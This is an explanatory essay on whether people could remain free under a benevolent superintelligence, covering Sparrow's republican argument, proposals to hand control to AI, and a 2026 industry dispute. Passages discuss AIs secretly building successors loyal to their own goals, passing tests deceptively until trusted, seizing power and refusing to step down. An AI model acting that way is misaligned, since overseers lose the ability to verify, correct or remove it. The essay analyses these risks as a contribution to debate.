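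Elephants are unusual, since most mammals live longer in zoos than in the wild. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) found this in 84 per cent of more than 50 species, most clearly in those with short, fast-paced lives. Longer life does not always mean better health. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* reports that zoo apes typically outlive wild ones but many are overweight. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* found a median survival of nearly 21 years in zoos against 13.5 in the wild, although chemical marks on the zoo birds' DNA suggested that their bodies were ageing faster. Zoos show that a keeper can protect animals from hunger and predators while failing to provide what they need to stay healthy, and that learning how to do so can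 take decades.

AI differs from human keepers in ways that make these comparisons uncertain. People need clean air, water and living soil, so protecting themselves also protects some wild animals, but a machine could do without any of these. As mammals, people respond to a calf partly because they evolved to care for helpless young. An AI would have no such instinct unless training produced something similar. On the other hand, an AI has no appetite for meat, and people, unlike elephants, can tell it what they want. People also have a chance to shape an AI's motives before it becomes powerful, whereas cattle had no influence over what humans became.

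### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to make AI care about people. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he called for "maternal instincts" in AI at a conference that August. Hinton expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain more control, so he doesn't think people can keep it submissive. American University's *Hinton and AI* quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

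Hinton wants AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". According to Entrepreneur, he said he didn't know how to give an AI maternal instincts but thought researchers should work on it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted developers to build in empathy and submission to humans. TechCentral.ie (2026) criticised the gender roles in Hinton's proposal and noted that he was still developing the idea in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026.

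A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Her care evolved over a long time because mothers who looked after their young left more descendants. Maternal care can still fail, and Clubb and colleagues list infanticide among the problems of zoo elephants. An AI has no biological children, so developers would have to produce its concern for people in some other way, and could not assume that it would be as strong as a mother's.

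A good mother also wants her child to grow up. In Hinton's comparison, people remain babies while the AI becomes more capable, so its care might never end. Williamson's mother loved him but kept him in a crib too long. A maternal AI might protect people more reliably than a curious one, but its makers would have to give it an interest in people's independence as well as their safety. Soares expects such preferences to come out distorted, so the makers would also have to make sure the AI cared about people as they are.

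### Care that models might learn from human writing

Developers may not have to create this concern from nothing. Christiano hopes an AI would be slightly kind partly because of what it learns from human writing. But that writing also contains reasons for treating other beings badly. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* warns that AI could learn that greater intelligence justifies exploitation, and might then farm people. It is reasonable to worry that AI could learn this, but farming seems less likely than neglect, since a superintelligence would probably have no use for people.

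*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured how writing about AI in the training data changes a model's behaviour. The researchers trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial news articles, research papers, science fiction passages, film plots and other documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes decisions, and the AIs behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

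The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. One set of questions came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations like those in that set. The researchers wrote no documents for a separate set based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread.

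| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped much more than removing the discussion of AI. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions is the most impressive result, because the model had read no documents written for those questions. The effect also lasted through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Tice and colleagues told the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

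The bad examples had a weaker effect. They made no difference on the textbook questions, and after the further training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Their results therefore don't support the fear that every story about a murderous computer makes real AIs more dangerous.

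A model that picks the right answer from two options may not act on that answer when doing real work, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for realistic tests. They also found that the good examples did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general. If a model learns concern for humans from text, later training may therefore easily damage that concern.

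The experiment also didn't measure affection. In the good examples, an AI considers a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers or seizing power, and decides against it. A benevolent keeper would fail many of these tests, because it has already taken power and won't give it back. Stories about the Culture's Minds might teach a model to be kind to people, to rule them, or both. Tice and colleagues didn't test these effects separately.

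## Whether people can be free under a benevolent superior

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it always cared about them. He begins with the remark about pets that Darrach attributed to Minsky, and replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Some of the people who build AI believe instead that a kind and capable enough AI ought to run things. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued about this in public.

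### Sparrow's argument from domination

People often think of freedom as the absence of interference, so that a woman is free to travel if nobody stops her. Sparrow relies on an older tradition called republicanism, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s. Republicans say she is free to travel only if nobody has the power to stop her at will. One of Pettit's later examples is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Her husband dotes on her and lets her do nearly everything she likes, but the law of the time lets him forbid any of it.

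Pettit calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference affects choices that the other party is in a position to make.

The second condition, that the interference be arbitrary, matters most. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, and nothing forces them to consider the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax office interferes with everybody, but in a well-run democracy the law limits what it can demand, courts hear complaints against it, and voters can replace the government that directs it. Pettit therefore doesn't count ordinary taxation as domination.

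A friendly superintelligence would clearly have the capacity to interfere in human choices. Sparrow argues that its interference would be arbitrary even if it acted only for people's good, because a benevolent dictator does the same and is still a dictator. Following Pettit, he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if people can effectively contest it. A government has to be "hostage to reason", which means it must listen to its citizens' arguments and lose its power if it fails to convince them, in the last resort by being overthrown. A superintelligence could listen more patiently than any government, but people who remained unconvinced could not take away its power.

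Sparrow gives a similar reply to a suggestion he draws from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, that a friendly AI might serve as an executive, asking people what they want and then finding the best way to bring it about. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for this, but argues that a superintelligent AI would carry out people's decisions only for as long as it wanted to. Votes in Banks's Culture likewise take effect only for as long as the AIs that run it choose to honor them.

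Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which says that citizens who don't dominate one another can look each other in the eye without servility. An AI probably won't have eyes, and Sparrow doubts that looking into its cameras would reassure anyone. He expects people to try to please it, as dogs do their owners, and to worry about its reaction when they make plans. Underhill fails the test at the end of Williamson's story, when he tells his humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

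As Sparrow acknowledges, the eyeball test works only if people have an accurate sense of who has power over them. It can detect a harsh keeper but is poor at detecting a charming one. The citizens of Asimov's world would pass the test because they don't know that the Machines control them. Someone who chats every day with a warm, funny AI might also pass, even if that AI could quickly ruin them.

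Sparrow concludes that work on making AI friendly is a distraction. If there is a real risk of superintelligence, he thinks people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He suspects that writers on friendly AI neglect the question of power partly because their funders are already so powerful. That may explain the neglect, but it doesn't strengthen his argument.

A critic could object that, by Pettit's conditions, the citizens of almost any democracy may already be living under domination, because the army could overthrow the government. The best reply is that domination is a matter of degree, and it is milder when many independent people would have to agree before anyone could abuse the power. A coup needs thousands of soldiers, and many of them might refuse. A single superintelligence that ran its own factories and weapons could abuse its power without anyone's agreement.

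### An AI that could never want to do harm

Sparrow admits that one case pushes republican intuitions to their limits: an AI that we know for certain would never want to act against humanity. He argues that people would still be at its mercy, because it could hurt them if it did want to. They would be free only if its design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind with such limits would be a real agent. Making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent.

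There is very little difference between an AI that will never want something and one that cannot want it. If engineers understood a mind well enough to guarantee its behaviour for a thousand years, they would presumably base that guarantee on something in its design. Sparrow's argument is stronger in the realistic case, where people expect the AI to stay friendly but nobody can guarantee it.

A guarantee against harm can still allow an AI to restrict people's freedom. Williamson's humanoids, for example, take away Aurora's needles to prevent harm. A better guarantee would stop the AI from overriding a refusal. People could then successfully contest its decisions, so by Pettit's conditions it would not dominate them, however clever it was. But CelestAI respects every refusal and gets its way by asking again, so the guarantee would also have to rule out manipulation.

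Whoever built this limit into the AI might be able to remove it. If a company can retrain an AI that obeys people, or a government controls one, the public is exposed to the power of that company or government instead of the AI's. Sparrow's argument therefore also applies to some kinds of human control, because an AI that faithfully obeys five people could help them dominate everyone else.

### Children and parents

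Parents have nearly all the powers over a small child that Sparrow fears an AI would have over us. A four-year-old can complain about bedtime but can't overrule it. Few people think this wrongs the child, and Hinton's hope for motherly AI depends on us finding that relationship attractive.

Human parents face checks that a superintelligence would not. Teachers and doctors notice neglect, and a court can take a child away. Children also grow up and can judge how their parents raised them. Their approval is decent evidence that they were raised well because by then they can withhold it, whereas people who never left an AI's care could not judge it with the same independence.

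Parents have authority because a young child can't yet manage its own life, not because they are more intelligent. A brilliant woman has no right to run her neighbour's household, and a clever 12-year-old still has to obey dull parents. So an AI's far greater intelligence would not by itself give it a parent's authority over adults. Defenders of the comparison could reply that adults will be as helpless with the technology of 2040 as toddlers are with a stove. That may be true of decisions about engineered viruses, but it is hard to believe of decisions about whom to marry or what to do on a Sunday. The comparison supports giving an AI a few narrow powers at most.

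It does show that domination can be the right arrangement for somebody. Sparrow also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that they should see this as a threat, not a promise.

### The case for handover

In a *handover*, humanity deliberately gives an AI control over the direction of humanity's future. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), Alexander distinguishes handover from *successionism*, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects successionism. People who favour handover still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best.

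The most persuasive argument for accepting a benevolent superior treats government as a service. People need somebody to keep the peace and run the courts, so they have reason to prefer whoever does it best. Human governments have started wars and allowed famines. If an AI could govern with far fewer deaths, anyone who insisted on human rulers would have to explain to the victims why human rule mattered so much. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes how supporters compare this with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

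Supporters can add that most people have very little political power to lose. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone who gave up that chance in return for an extra decade of healthy life might feel they had gained far more than they lost. An AI ruler could also be less intrusive than many human governments, as the Minds are in Banks's novels.

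The figure is misleading, though. Each vote counts for little only because the other voters have the rest of the power, and all the voters together can remove a president. After a complete handover, the whole electorate would be as powerless as a single voter is now.

The comparison with cars is also incomplete because people disagree about what good government is, and much of politics consists of that disagreement. Everyone agrees on what a crash is, so we can count crashes per million miles and compare. A passenger who dislikes self-driving cars can also take a train, but if one AI governed the whole world, people would have no other provider to turn to, so it would be hard to call them its customers.

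A whole population might still freely choose to hand control to a superior power, and stopping them would seem to restrict their freedom too. John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law should not enforce it, because respect for a man's choices can't justify an agreement that ends all his later ones. Handing over control raises a further difficulty because it would also bind people born after the decision.

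### Five versions, from guardian to God

Parekh lists the five versions of handover that Alexander describes, and their names suggest how much each AI would control. The last column of the table shows the result of applying Pettit's test to each version.

| Version | What the name suggests | Could people overrule the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | People govern, but an AI steps in if they threaten the constitution | Not once it has stepped in |
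| President Claude | An AI heads the government | Yes, if it leaves office when people dismiss it |
| Parliament of Angels | Many benevolent AIs decide together | Only if people keep a veto |
| Night Watchman | An AI prevents violence and similar wrongs, and leaves people to do the rest | Not within its own field |
| God | An AI arranges the world as it sees fit | No |

The name Kemalist comes from Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of his secular state. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time later returned power to civilians. "Night watchman" is an old nickname for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. Nozick defended such a state in the same book that contains his experience machine.

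Pettit's test depends less on how much an AI does than on whether people can dismiss it. An AI president that wrote every law and ran every ministry would not dominate voters if it really left when they told it to. Limiting an AI's role is safer only if something outside the AI enforces the limit. An AI night watchman that nobody could dismiss would dominate everyone even if it went years without interfering in anyone's life, because it alone would decide when its duties required it to act.

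In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that Alexander seems to prefer the fifth version. She quotes him as saying that if people had built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". If his condition holds, the suggestion is hard to fault on grounds of welfare. A fully aligned AI would know what people value, including how much they value running their own affairs, and might leave most decisions to them. But people would then govern themselves because the AI had decided to let them, which is what Sparrow objects to.

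Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. It sets out a "Plan A" in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each side can presumably destroy the computers the other needs for AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

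Several of these forecasters also wrote AI 2027, which includes a race that ends in human extinction. Plan A addresses several dangers in that story, because no company is far enough ahead to seize control and nobody has to trust an AI they have studied for only months. People who oppose handing control to AI could support most of the plan, since the extra ten years would be just as useful for finding a way to keep humans in control.

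### Teslo on consent and Zhou on conflict

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay on 11 November 2026. She opens with an employee of a major AI company who told her that superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity. He did not want this outcome, but he saw no way to stop it and thought it much better than everyone dying. She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in central jobs inside them. The estimate is rough at best, because it comes from her conversations.

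Her main objection is that nobody has asked the rest of humanity. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most people would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish the AI's benevolence, and expects people to struggle to stay useful to one another. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she adds that technology companies used to promise people more control over their lives, and that this is the first technology whose stated goal is to reduce that control.

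Alexander could partly answer this by holding a referendum, and a large majority might even vote for handover if the alternative looked like extinction. But Teslo's employee shows why such a vote would mean little. If the companies first make superintelligence unavoidable and then ask people whether they want a kind one, voters are in the position of the ship's master whom the tug offered "£1,000 or no rope". Consent would mean much more if people could give or refuse it before anyone built superintelligence.

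In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) says he doesn't think anyone could build the fully aligned AI that Alexander imagines. He sees every person as "a coalition of wills wrestling for control", and every group too, so there is no single human will for an AI to follow. He argues that an AI that settled all of humanity's conflicts for good would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He writes "I do not consent" on his own behalf.

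Zhou is right that any ruler has to disappoint somebody. Human governments do too, but people who lose an election can win the next one, which is much of the reason they accept defeat. A superintelligence could copy this by letting groups take turns or by giving each its own territory. Disagreement among people therefore doesn't rule out a tolerable AI government, but the AI would have to choose between rival ideas of fairness, and the people who lost by its choice could never reopen the question.

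He also thinks people are already giving up their own voices without a vote. He hears Claude in conference slides, emails and videos, and says many voices have collapsed into one. If he is right, people could have little independence of mind left by the time anyone asks them about a handover.

### The dispute of November 2026

The public argument began with an October lecture by Dean Ball, a colleague of Sam Altman's and head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The Harvard Crimson covered it in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take more and more control of governments and companies. He called this a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball,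 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

A week later, Madison Mills of Axios wrote that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. Unnamed sources told her that some employees there agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old product slide, made public in a court case, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

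Mills collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that in life- and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In another interview that month he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first. In 2024 he had imagined AIs leading scientific research and giving orders to humans. But Mills reported that he also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

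The rivals she quoted did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

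Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei compared the question with old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting an AI finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and had mixed views about the latter. He said society might need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI, and to slow some uses of AI so that people can adapt to losing jobs.

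In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accuses his competitors of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

Observers disagreed about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of, and doubted that the "god in a box" slide had gone through full corporate approval. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that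 he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has rejected the consensus that Ball describes.

Mills and Amodei contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Mills reported what some employees believe, and Amodei, their chief executive, can't settle that by giving his own opinion. Nobody she quoted had proposed surrendering free will, and most of Amodei's remarks are about AI doing work, which he still wants in many cases. A passage in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify. It describes one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps following principles derived from human values.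 Distributing resources is a large part of what governments do, so an AI with that job would be governing, even if its makers called it automation.

Both sides also had money at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and OpenAI competes with it for customers. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose handover, and their companies sell AI that does more and more without supervision.

### What polls show

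Connor Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the public. Castro's article on the dispute cites polls on related matters, including a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. A person could hold both opinions and still like the idea of an AI judge.

Older surveys by IE University in Madrid came closer to the question. In 2019 the university asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25 per cent were somewhat or totally in favour. In 2021 it asked people in 11 countries whether they would replace some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data.

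| IE University, 2021: replace some members of parliament with an AI | Result |
|---|---|
| Europeans overall | 51% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Italy | 59% in favour |
| United Kingdom | 69% against |
| United States | 60% against |
| China | 75% in favour |

IE University surveyed 2,769 people, or about 250 per country if it divided the sample evenly, so each national figure could easily be wrong by six percentage points. The answers probably reflect people's opinions of members of parliament as much as their opinions of AI. An AI with only some of the seats could lose a vote, and people could later abolish its seats, so even enthusiastic respondents had not agreed to anything like Alexander's fifth version. Both surveys were conducted before ChatGPT was released, and few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI.

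### Whether freedom matters in itself

Sparrow thinks that living at another's mercy is bad even if no harm ever follows. Someone who judges governments only by how people's lives turn out will see no loss if the AI never misuses its power. Neither can prove the other wrong, but most people seem to care at least somewhat about being in another's power, even when it isn't misused. Many would feel insulted to learn that a relative had secretly controlled their bank account for years, even if the relative had never touched the money.

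People probably don't value freedom without limit. About 60 million people die each year, and if accepting an AI ruler were the only way to save most of them, only an unusually strict republican would refuse. But the choice is seldom that stark, because an AI can design a cancer drug without governing anyone, as Amodei's distinction implies, and people can decide for themselves whether to take it. To justify handing over power, an AI would have to offer something that only a ruler can provide, such as an end to war or a guarantee that nobody builds a dangerous AI. The case for handing over power therefore rests much more on security than on medicine or wealth.

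### Whether anyone can verify benevolence

Alexander's argument begins after people have concluded that the AI is aligned. But they could be wrong, and a superintelligence that wanted power would be very good at convincing them it was aligned.

Suppose an AI has an even chance of being benevolent. We give it ten tests. A benevolent AI always passes, while a malevolent one has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test by luck. If the AI passes all ten, the probability that it is benevolent rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Now suppose that nine out of ten malevolent AIs would recognise every test and behave well until it was over. The same ten passes would raise the probability only to about 53 per cent, and a thousand more would hardly change it.

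Behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the kind of AI that people should worry about most. Researchers might do better by examining the AI's internal workings, which would be harder for it to fake. They would need to understand those workings very well, and would probably need help from other AIs, whose benevolence would also be in question. Supporters of handover can fairly say that nobody verifies the benevolence of human leaders either, but a mistake about a human leader usually ends, because leaders die and depend on people who can refuse to obey them.

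### Whether people could take control back

If people could cancel a handover of power to an AI, they would need much less certainty before trying one. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that no generation has the right to bind the next, and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years. An AI's powers could lapse on a similar schedule unless people renewed them.

But an expiry date needs someone to enforce it. After 19 years the AI might run the power stations and the police, and people might have forgotten how to run them. They would then depend on its willingness to step down. That willingness could still reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad ruler, but perhaps not by much, because an AI with bad values has more reason than a good one to keep power. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI turns out badly and a 10 per cent chance that it refuses to leave. The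 chance of both would be 0.5 per cent if they were independent, but because they are linked it could be close to 5 per cent.

A trial period, like a test, can't reliably show whether an AI should be given permanent power, because an AI that wanted such power would govern well until it got it. The safest grants of power are therefore those that people could withdraw by force if necessary, because they had kept enough skill, equipment and independent computers to manage without the AI. But a country that keeps all of these has given the AI little power.

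### Whether people can keep control at all

Mowshowitz opposes handover but thinks its other opponents have no workable plan. He says that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He thinks the leaders of AI companies have nothing better to offer than a handover, know that people don't want one, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that wiser AIs will help find an answer.

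Competition is the main reason that control might be unstable. Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. A rival that checks one decision in a hundred would need only about one reviewer and could move much faster. If the AI made a million decisions a day, the careful company would need more than 10,000 reviewers and would probably stop checking or go out of business. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who observes that organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI because those that do so succeed.

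People could lose control this way without deciding to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any longer. Elections would still take place, but the winners would have little choice except to follow their AI's advice. Asimov's Machines came to power in much the same way.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, offers one of the more detailed plans for keeping humans in control. He wants people to use AIs to monitor other AIs, and to keep the trustworthy ones far enough ahead to hold back the rest. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type but notes how much Barak concedes. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present course. His plan requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know how to set or enforce one.

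Mowshowitz's own preference has a stricter version of the same requirement, since governments would have to stop superintelligence everywhere and keep it stopped. *AI 2040* also depends on the United States and China agreeing to wait. Someone who expects such an agreement to hold has good reason to resist handover, because people would have time to look for something better. If they expect it to fail, they may favour the kindest AI available, as Teslo's resigned employee does, and still agree with Sparrow that people will not be free under it.
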